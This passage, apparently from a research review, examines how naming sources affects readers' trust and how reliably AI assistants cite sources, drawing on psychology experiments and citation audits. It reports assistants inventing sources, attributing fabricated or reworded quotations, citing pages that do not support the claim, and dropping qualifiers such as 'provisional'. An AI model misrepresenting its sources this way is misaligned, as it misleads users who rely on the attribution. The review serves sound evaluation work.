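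This means that an assistant's attribution can push two users in opposite directions. If the assistant attributes a claim to a health agency, a user who trusts the agency may become more likely to accept the claim, while a user who thinks the agency is corrupt may become less likely to. If the claim is right, the attribution leads the second user towards underreliance. Whether naming the source improves decisions depends on how well users' trust in sources matches the sources' accuracy, and the match may be poor on politically divided subjects.

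### Small changes in wording may go unnoticed

The rule that reporters should write "said" seems to matter more to people who have learned it than to ordinary readers. In two recent experiments, researchers gave people an article about a 17-year-old pilot's record-breaking solo flight. Its eight attributions all used "said" in one version, "told the reporter" in another and "told me" in a third. In the first experiment, 139 students from journalism and mass communication courses rated the "told me" version lower for quality and credibility and thought less of its author. Many called the style unprofessional, and some cited AP's rules. In the second, with 250 other adults, the wording made no measurable difference. They scored the article's overall quality at 63 out of 100 with "said", 64 with "told the reporter" and 67 with "told me", differences well within chance.

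Many participants had not noticed the wording. When asked which of three phrases they had just read, only about half in each experiment chose correctly. Among the 250 adults, a third of those who had read "told me" chose correctly, which is the rate expected from guessing. Of those who had read "said", 75% chose correctly, but "said" is also the obvious guess for a news article.

The article was a cheerful story that gave readers little reason for doubt, and several participants said they might mind the wording more in a serious one. All three phrases were neutral about whether the source was telling the truth, so the experiments don't show whether readers notice "claimed". But given the results, it is risky to rely on a fine distinction between attributions to convey doubt. If an assistant writes "the notice states" when it has read the notice and "the notice reportedly states" when it hasn't,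 many users may miss the difference.

Jensen (2008), in *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, compared news reports that mentioned a study's limitations with reports that left them out. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the reports included the limitations. They also trusted both more when the scientists who had done the research stated the limitations than when outside scientists did.

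Jensen's reports combine the two kinds of hedge by expressing doubt and attributing it to someone. An assistant can do the same by writing "the agency describes this date as provisional" instead of "I'm not sure about this date". The charity then learns who has the doubt and whom to ask about it. In Collins and Hahn's experiments, by contrast, speakers gained little from putting "I suspect" in front of an implausible claim. Stating a specific limitation may help a speaker more than using a stock phrase of doubt, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

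### The discount for a bad source fades

Most experiments measure belief right after reading, but Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured it again four weeks later. They gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. The submarine article named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

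The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The opinion figures below are the share of cases in which a student's opinion had moved towards the article's position since before they read it, minus the share in which it had moved away.

| Measure | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change of opinion, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
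| Factual questions answered correctly, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions answered correctly, four weeks later | 64.5% | 66.7% |

The students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted. At first, distrust kept them from accepting what they had learned, a reaction Hovland and Weiss sum up as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". After four weeks the students still remembered much of the content, but the source no longer affected their opinions. Psychologists call a delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect.

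Forgetting the name may be part of the cause. Among students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it right after reading and 55% could four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss thought the discount could also fade in people who still remembered the source. A student asked about submarines might not think of Pravda, even if she could name it when asked who wrote the article. Hovland and Weiss therefore expected that reminding people of the source would bring the discount back.

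Hovland and Weiss have stronger evidence that agreement with trusted and distrusted sources converged than that agreement with distrusted sources rose. The significance test they report for the later shift covers the 18-point difference between the fall for trusted sources and the rise for distrusted ones, not the 7-point rise alone. They also had no group that read the articles without a source, so, as they acknowledge, the study can't show whether trusted names raised agreement, distrusted names lowered it, or both.

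### Why people lose track of who told them a fact

People can forget a claim's source within minutes. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reports 13 experiments with 7,510 participants. In most of them, people saw a series of faces with names, each beside two facts and two opinions. After answering some questions about themselves, they saw some of the claims again and picked who had made each one.

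In the first experiment, participants matched 47% of opinions to the right person but only 34% of facts. The gap was smaller in later experiments, usually three to five percentage points. With claims about an invented disease, they matched 36% of opinions and 33% of facts. Guessing would have given 8%, but participants still failed to match about two-thirds of the medical facts they had just read to the right person.

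Mirny and Spiller's explanation is that an opinion reveals something about the person who holds it. "Chocolate ice cream tastes better than zucchini" reflects the speaker's tastes, while anyone could say that Aristotle was a Greek philosopher. If this explanation is right, people should match facts about the speaker, such as "I play tennis every Monday", to the right person as easily as they match opinions, and they did. In another experiment, some participants learned that the people shown were only passing on book reviews written by others. They matched 27% of facts and 28% of opinions correctly, compared with 34% and 37% when the people shown had written the reviews.

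Three of the 13 experiments found no advantage for opinions. One of these used invented media outlets instead of people, and participants attributed 27% of opinions and 28% of facts to the correct outlet. An agency or a website is more like a media outlet than a person, so the advantage for opinions may not extend to the sources assistants cite. The low scores are more relevant here because people mostly ask assistants for facts.

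Some of the errors could be harmful, because readers may believe a doctor said something that came from an unqualified person. In an experiment with medical experts and laypeople as sources, participants were more likely to misattribute a layperson's statement to an expert if it was a fact than if it was an opinion.

### An attribution meant as a warning

Suppose an assistant tells the charity, "According to a forum post, the deadline is 14 March." The attribution works as a warning if someone at the charity reads it and checks the date right away. If she just puts 14 March in the calendar, a colleague who opens it in February won't see that the date came from a forum post. By then, the person who entered the date may remember it but not why she doubted it.

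Replacing the attribution with "probably" would not obviously help. Mirny and Spiller note that people often forget labels warning of suspected misinformation by the time they recall the information. Keeping the warning with the claim matters more than how it is phrased. An assistant that fills in a calendar or drafts a funding plan could put "from a forum post, not checked" beside the date, much as AP's reporters repeat an attribution when they return to a source's information. The note would remind the charity of the source when it acts on the date, and Hovland and Weiss expected such a reminder to lead people to discount the claim again.

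People forget good sources too. If the assistant later gives 4 March and credits the agency's call for applications, the charity has a good reason to prefer that date while it remembers where each date came from. Once it forgets both sources, it has no basis for choosing between the two dates.

The placement of the source may also matter, because a user who reads it first has the chance to doubt the claim while reading it. In Hovland and Weiss's booklets, the source's name came at the end of each article, so students could read the whole argument before learning whose it was. AP's rule puts the source in the same sentence as the claim. Assistants often put a link after a sentence or a list of links under the answer, which is closer to the booklets.

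### How far the comparison with assistants goes

The findings on memory probably apply to assistants, since they concern what readers do with text after reading it. The findings on belief are harder to apply. A news story has a reporter with a reputation and an editor who can ask where a quotation came from. AP forbids fabrication, publishes corrections and can dismiss staff who break its rules. It tries in this way to keep *f*, the chance that a source has been reported faithfully, close to 1, so its readers can reasonably concentrate on how good the source is. No editor checks an assistant's answer before the user sees it, which is one reason researchers audit how assistants cite news. AP's rules call for staff to check automatically produced content thoroughly and clearly identify the sources of its data.

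Readers don't reliably notice when a source doesn't exist. Hovland and Weiss used some fictitious but plausible sources, though they don't list which. The "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine", whose name resembles that of the real New England Journal of Medicine, appears to be one of them. Of the 208 students who rated it, 95% called it trustworthy. Like users whose assistant cites a plausible journal, the students had no reason to suspect a trick.

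An assistant also stands between the user and the source. In the terms of *Source cues in online news*, the assistant is the proximate source, which delivers the information, and the agency is a distal source behind it. In *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, Sundar and Nass (2001) gave 48 people the same six news stories but told them that news editors, the computer, other users or they themselves had selected the stories. The supposed selector changed how people perceived the stories. *The context of content* found no such effect for the outlet, so the effect may depend on the kind of proximate source. An assistant both selects and rewrites information, and users may judge it differently from either an editor or a website.

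Most of these studies measured credibility or agreement rather than whether readers rejected false claims. O'Keefe's analysis defines success as greater agreement with a message that names its sources, whether or not the message is true. Sundar's readers rated stories with quotations as more credible, but the study didn't test whether they could identify false stories. Both studies could have produced the same results if naming sources made people accept more claims, both true and false.

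## Whether assistants' sources exist and say what is claimed

How much users can trust "according to the agency" depends on *f*, the chance that the assistant reports its source faithfully. Researchers have run large audits of assistants' citations since 2025, and most of their results imply that *f* is well below 1.

### Two ways to arrive at "according to"

An assistant can search the web, add the pages it finds to the model's input and summarise them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If it then writes "according to the agency's call for applications", the text of the call may well be in the input. Without a search, the model can produce the same phrase even if the call was not in its training data, because it learned the pattern from many other sentences that credit a date to an agency. Users therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the call was in the input.

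Assistants are much more accurate about recent events when they can search the web. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, mostly less than a day old. With search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%; guessing among the five options would give 20%. But assistants that can search don't always do so. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) discusses this and describes a Wired test in which some assistants gave wildly inaccurate answers about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

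Even after a search, an assistant may cite a source that it did not take the claim from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced what happens inside a model that uses retrieved documents. They found that whether the model cites a passage is separate from whether it took the statement from that passage. A model could therefore retrieve the agency's call, take the deadline from memory and still cite the call as its source.

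Source phrases also affect the models that receive them. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 phrases to trivia questions, such as "Wikipedia says it's", and had models complete the answer. Although the models had no Wikipedia page to consult, phrases that mentioned a source or a kind of evidence raised GPT-3's accuracy on three of four sets of questions. GPT-4 answered 82.0% of questions correctly after such phrases and 79.9% after the others. Accuracy was lowest after phrases that took the answer for granted. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14% of capital cities correctly, though it named all of them correctly after many other phrases.

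Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating their training text. In one popular training dataset, text from question-and-answer websites tended to express doubt in the answers and certainty in the questions. Weller and colleagues (2023) used this kind of sensitivity to wording by adding "according to" instructions to prompts, which made models quote more from their training text. Naming a source in a prompt may lead a model to better text, but the gains in Zhou's experiments were a few percentage points. A model's completion of "Wikipedia says it's" is not evidence that Wikipedia contains the answer.

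### Sources that do not exist

In 2023 a US federal court sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting court decisions that an AI system had made up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses the case to show what can happen when people rely on apparent authority.

Invented sources were still common in some products two years later. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports February 2025 tests by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses, though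 the other tools did this far less often. Across the 200 queries put to Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

By 2026, most cited sources seem to exist. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions and found that nearly all the papers and clinical trials they cited were real, except those from GLM-5.1, which mostly invented trial registration numbers. This test is not directly comparable to the Tow Center's, because the Tow Center asked for one particular article, while a model answering a research question can cite anything relevant.

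A dead link doesn't prove that the assistant invented the source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations were unreachable, depending on the model, which they attribute to pages that had moved or closed. One model cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a US government report, at an address the government had shut down months before. Users get the same error page whether the source was invented or its page has moved or closed. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, worried that readers who followed invented links to its site would think it had removed articles without explanation.

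### Real sources that do not support the claim

NRK's complaint comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest international studies of how assistants handle news. For the study, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with public broadcasters in 18 countries to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged 2,709 answers that the free versions gave in May and June 2025. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers, more than with accuracy (20%) or missing context (14%). The rate of sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The sourcing figures include answers that gave no source, which was mainly a problem with Gemini.

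The most basic fault the journalists found was citing a page that did not contain the claim. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting anything. Some answers also listed pages they did not use. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak, but referred to only three of them.

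Quotations were not always reliable either. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed a quotation to a council spokesperson that the BBC could not find anywhere, and reworded another from a union leader while keeping the quotation marks. An excerpt beside a link can therefore be as unreliable as the rest of the answer if the model writes it. Users can rely on the excerpt without opening the link only if software copies it directly from the page.

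The BBC had run an earlier round of the study, and between the two rounds the share of its answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July 2026, cites the 2025 results.

Newer audits use automated judges instead of journalists, so they can check far more citations. Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they pointed to. A language model did the judging, and its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. By its ratings, 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% across the models. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the AI Overviews that Google shows above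 its search results, the cited text supported only 47.1% of 12,175 statements about health. The rate was similar for high-risk questions (46.4%) and low-risk ones (45.0%). Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

An audit's failure rate depends heavily on how it counts partial support. In *OpenBioRQ*, the cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%. The failure rate is therefore about 16% if partial support counts as success and about 63% if it counts as failure. A second automated judge found no support in 10.6% of cases. Differences this large make it unwise to infer a trend from audits that used different questions and judges.

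Suzgun and colleagues got more favourable results. When the chatbots they tested found the right article, they almost always extracted the right answer, and more than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong article or none. Accuracy was lowest for questions in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89–91% for other languages, and for these questions the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. But each question asked for one detail from one article. An ordinary answer combines several pages with what the model learned in training, so the model has more chances to cite the wrong page for a claim.

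A claim may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. All ten models in the audit by Seo and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80–100% of cases. The chance that a claim is true even though the assistant has misreported the source, *b*, is probably high for well-known facts like this. It will be much lower for a deadline that an agency announced last week.

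If an assistant reports its sources faithfully 69% of the time, roughly what Seo and colleagues found, and a faithfully reported source is right 95% of the time, a reader who trusts every attribution overestimates the chance that a claim is true. The overestimate is about 5 percentage points if 80% of the claims with misreported sources are true anyway, and about 20 points if only 30% are. Misreported sources do the most harm on questions that the model could not have answered from memory, which are also the questions for which users most need a source.

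### Good sources and faithful reports do not go together

Seo and colleagues also rated whether each source was of a suitable type for its subject. A personal blog might suit a cooking question but not a medical one. They found 27.1% of citations unsuitable, and no model did well at both citing suitable sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

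GPT-5's combination is probably worse for readers who judge a claim by its source's name. Misreporting a source misleads them more when the source is reputable, and GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions. Readers of Claude Haiku's answers would more often see a blog cited and have a reason to be careful.

Differences between companies explained 88% of the variation among models in fidelity and 96% in suitability. Larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same company. Seo and colleagues think the search systems behind the models largely determine which sources appear. The model itself has more influence on how faithfully it uses them. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for the company's standard model. Developers have since released newer models, so these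 rates may not apply to current products.

A long list of references is little reason to trust an answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented only 13.1% of its sources, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers misrepresented at least one source. When Seo and colleagues also counted unsuitable and off-purpose sources, 71.3% to 96.1% of answers had at least one bad citation, depending on the model.

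The number of references an assistant gives may simply be a product setting. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine assistants in July 2025 and examined the 1,517 references in the answers. In repeated trials, Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which the researchers think reflects a fixed rule. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1.

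Ouyang and Narechania scored each reference from 1 to 4 on whether it was current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average total, 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. Alibaba's Qwen came second of the nine for authority (3.22) but last for accuracy (2.27) and relevance (2.03). The scoring method may partly explain Qwen's uneven scores. Invented or unreachable references automatically got the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance, but the researchers judged authority from whatever details were available. An invented article attributed to a respected journal would therefore score high on authority and low on the other two, as would a real but irrelevant one.

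A group called Forum AI also found poor source selection in a study of election questions. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three different faults, and only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

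### Doubts that disappear on the way

An assistant can also cite the right page but leave out its qualifications. If the agency's call for applications gives 14 March as a provisional deadline, an answer that says "according to the agency's call for applications, the deadline is 14 March" gets the date right but makes the agency sound more certain than it is. A user who opens the link may see the date, feel reassured and stop reading before the word "provisional".

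The journalists in the EBU study found several versions of this. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists to a Wikipedia page. The page had attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article, but Gemini left out that attribution. The same answer quoted a satirical radio segment without mentioning that it was satire. In another answer to the question, Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

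The audits make it hard to tell how often assistants leave out doubts stated in their sources. Seo and colleagues designed a five-level scale partly to catch claims that had lost an important qualifier, but found few cases between full support and none. *OpenBioRQ*, by contrast, classed nearly half of its citations as partly supporting the claim. This difference may come from the subject matter, since research papers state more reservations than most web pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) has a label for claims that the source supports only in broader or less precise terms. A claim that leaves out the word "provisional" could fall into any of these middle categories, but so could one that exaggerates a figure or that the source only half covers.

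### Authorities that cannot be looked up

An auditor can't check a phrase like "experts say" against its source, because the assistant gives none. Citation audits leave such phrases out or count them as missing sources, so their error rates are little help in judging these phrases. Biswas and Lin instead counted how often assistants appeal to outside authority at all.

The researchers used two collections of real conversations. One contained conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly, and the other contained ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release for research. The most recent conversations date from October 2025. From 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, the researchers selected the 368,644 in which the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had responded to it.

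Attribution language, such as a mention of research, reports or experts, appeared in 31.9% of these answers, and a web address appeared in 1.33%. Answers with attributions were hardly more likely than others to contain an address. The attribution count includes both named and unnamed sources, so it shows how often assistants mention an authority without giving a web address, but not how often they leave the authority unnamed.

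A person reviewed about 20 of the answers that the word-matching software had flagged as containing attributions, and about two-thirds did (a precision of 0.67). Correcting for the false positives lowers the share of answers with attributions to about 21.4% and the ratio to about 16 to 1. The sample was small, and Biswas and Lin consider any ratio from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1 plausible. They didn't measure how many attributions the software missed, and counting those would raise the ratio again.

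The web addresses are a larger uncertainty, because the record of a shared or exported conversation may lose links that were on the screen. Perplexity's and Grok's records have a separate field for sources, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's do not. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's recorded answers contain a written web address, but in *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, all but one of Perplexity's 380 answers had a citation. In that audit, ChatGPT gave no citation in 14.5% of its answers, and the figure across all three products tested was 7.3%. The questions were different, but the wide gap between the records and the audit suggests that the exported records miss many links. The ratio users saw was therefore probably less lopsided than the 24 to 1 in the records.

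Perplexity's records allow a closer check because they list sources for some answers. In a separate count with a stricter definition, 10.3% of its answers contained wording that resembled a citation, and 39.8% of those had no link or source in the record.

### What users wrote next

Biswas and Lin also used a language model to classify each user's next message as checking the answer (asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?"), disputing it (objecting or offering a correction), or accepting it (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or disputed 28.7% of the answers.

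The ratios below compare answers with a feature to answers without it, after adjusting for factors such as topic, model and length. A ratio of 1.10 for checking means that if users normally check 10 answers for every 100 they accept, they check 11 for every 100 when the feature is present.

| Feature of the answer | Ratio for checking (95% interval) | Ratio for disputing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
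| Attribution | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) | 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10) |
| Uncertainty | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.14) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
| Strong confidence | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |
| Advice to check the answer | 1.23 (1.18 to 1.28) | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Web address (simpler adjustment) | 1.73 (1.51 to 1.99) | 1.86 (1.68 to 2.07) |

Users checked and disputed slightly more when answers included attributions or expressed uncertainty. Uncertainty was the only feature clearly linked more strongly to one than the other, with a difference of just 6% in favour of checking. The pattern was stronger in conversations about technical problems, where users who saw uncertain wording checked more (1.08) but disputed less (0.86), perhaps because someone fixing a computer treats "it may be the driver" as an invitation to ask for more detail.

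These are associations, and the wording may not be what prompted the users. People who ask contentious questions may get more answers that cite research and may also argue more. "Which studies?" is also an obvious reply to an answer that says "studies show" without naming one. Neither the wording of an answer nor its context (the topic and aim of the user's first message and the point the conversation had reached) predicted the next message well, but wording was the weaker predictor. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five classified replies, users checked or disputed about 70% of answers or more.

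The records also don't show which answers were right or whether users clicked on the sources. If users checked mostly wrong answers, the extra checking would reduce overreliance, but if they checked right and wrong answers alike, it might only slow them down. Without clicks, a user who opened the agency's call, confirmed the date and moved on is counted as accepting the answer, the same as one who never looked.

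Ouyang and Narechania recorded clicks, but from only 12 students. The students had to judge the accuracy of the nine assistants' answers and were not instructed to use the references. They used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for assistants with less accurate references.

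## How named sources and links change reliance on assistants

Citing a source can make an assistant's answer look credible, so that users accept it without checking, or it can lead them to a page that confirms or contradicts the answer. When an answer looks more credible, users are more likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong, unless the assistant cites better sources for its right answers. Checking the source can help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they read the page.

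A link lends an answer credibility and makes it easy to check. Naming a source without a link, as in "according to the agency," mostly adds credibility, because users who want to check the answer must first find the document. Researchers can best separate these two effects by including wrong answers in an experiment and recording whether people adopt them.

### Links beside right and wrong answers

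In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. For one question, participants had to find how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and gave the right number.

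The participants did each task twice, the second time with suggested prompts such as a request for sources. Across both rounds, they reached a right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from "Theta", an invented assistant that was right half the time. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. The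 researchers never told them which answers were right.

Kim and colleagues measured reliance by whether a participant's final answer agreed with Theta's. The last column below shows agreement with Theta's right answers minus agreement with its wrong ones. Someone who accepted right and wrong answers equally often would score zero, and someone who accepted every right answer and no wrong ones would score 100.

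| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Kim and colleagues found that when answers came without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10. If links had only reassured participants, acceptance of both would have risen. The effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = .002), though they don't report the rise for right answers as significant by itself. Participants still overrelied on the assistant, accepting more than two-thirds of the wrong answers when they saw links without an explanation.

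Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They also seem to have weakened the benefit of links. Links widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers by 16.2 points without an explanation, but by only 7.6 points with one. Participants opened links for 28% of wrong answers without an explanation and 22% of those with one, perhaps because a fluent explanation made opening a link seem unnecessary. Both the smaller benefit and the drop in link opening could be due to chance.

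Many assistants should still include explanations with their links. By the table's figures, adding an explanation to links leads to more correct final answers when the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it makes users accept about six more right answers and about one more wrong answer out of every 100 answers. Links alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

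Users can also spot an error from the explanation alone. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and Kim and colleagues had not added these deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

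The negative scores in the table come partly from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues tested 32 questions on a separate group and kept 12 that fewer than half of that group answered correctly. Wrong answers to such questions tend to sound more plausible than right ones. Some participants who agreed with Theta's wrong answers would therefore probably have believed them without an assistant.

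The links were also better than many that real assistants give. All of them led to real, relevant pages, and the pages were mostly accurate. So when Theta was wrong, its sources tended to contradict it, and a participant who read them could find the error. The links would have helped less if Theta had repeated mistakes from bad sources.

### What happened when people opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. The comparison below combines responses with and without explanations.

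| Links | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 |
| Shown, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 |
| Shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 |

People were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had opened a link. They chose whether to open one, though, so some of the gap may exist because careful people, who might have done better than average without any links, were more likely to click. Those who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Some may have looked at the page without finding the figure they needed.

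Participants who saw links but opened none also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than participants who saw no links. If the only effect of unopened links were to make answers seem more credible, these participants should have accepted more wrong answers. The difference is under five points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The participants' ratings give clearer evidence that links reassure people. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised the rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. Links also cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 47%. In their written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it, but 29 said they had gone against it when it gave no sources. One called missing links "a red flag".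 Whether Theta gave links was unrelated to whether its answer was right, so people who rejected answers for lacking links rejected right answers too. Rejecting such answers makes sense if assistants omit sources mainly when they are wrong.

How often people open links depends heavily on the setting. Participants checked sources for 63.8% of the answers that had them in the think-aloud study, where a researcher was present, and for 25.8% in the online experiment. Users' own accounts suggest more checking than this. Most of the 1,000 people surveyed in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said they verify answers at least some of the time. They do much of this checking through searches outside the assistant, which a count of link clicks would miss.

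### Trust in citations that people rarely inspect

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences where necessary. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, displayed as bracketed numbers. Hovering over a number showed a web address.

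Some participants saw valid citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. These pages were relevant but were not ChatGPT's sources. Other participants saw random citations, which the researchers took from answers to other people's questions.

Citations raised average trust by about 0.4 points, from 7.73 with none to 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. There was no reliable difference between one citation and five.

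Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that the increase in trust from citations "held true even when the citations were random". In their results section, they also report that participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. These findings can both be true if random citations raise trust, but by less than valid ones. In the main regression, a citation adds 0.394 points to trust and a random one subtracts 0.268, which leaves answers with random citations 0.126 points above answers with none.

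That remainder is too small to support the abstract's claim. Chance could easily produce a gap of about that size with this many ratings, and Ding and colleagues don't report a direct test of it across all answers. They compared random citations with no citations for the answers whose citations participants had checked, and found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73). The safest reading is that valid citations raised trust and random ones may have raised it slightly or not at all.

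The penalty for random citations is puzzling. Valid and random citations looked the same unless a participant pointed at the citation number, and participants did so in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). So few checks can hardly have lowered the whole group's average by a quarter of a point. Ding and colleagues also found no fall in trust after a check, which is evidence against the possibility that seeing one random citation made people suspicious of the rest. Part of the penalty may come from differences between the people in each group. The regression treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

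Even 9.77% overstates how often people read a source, because this experiment counted merely pointing at a citation number as a check. Participants with five citations were more likely to check at least once than those with one (58% against 25%), but they also had more numbers to point at, deliberately or by accident. Checked answers got lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues expected this based on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting people means not monitoring them. The ratings can't show whether participants checked because they already doubted an answer or began to doubt it after checking.

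The experiment didn't record whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. But it does suggest that users learn little about an assistant's citations by using it. Most never see a bad citation, and those who did see one trusted the next answer about as much as before.

### A named source with no link

Spoken answers are a natural test of how people judge credibility without checking sources, since a listener has nothing to click. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz ran two experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Each participant either read six search results from an invented service on a screen or heard the same text in a smart speaker's voice. Half the results contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. The researchers randomly attributed each result to a credible source (such as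 an official authority), a less credible one (such as a lifestyle magazine) or no source.

Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each result was on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages from the first experiment.

| | Credible source | Less credible source | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read on a screen | 5.65 | 5.30 | 5.37 |
| Heard from a speaker | 5.80 | 5.40 | 5.79 |

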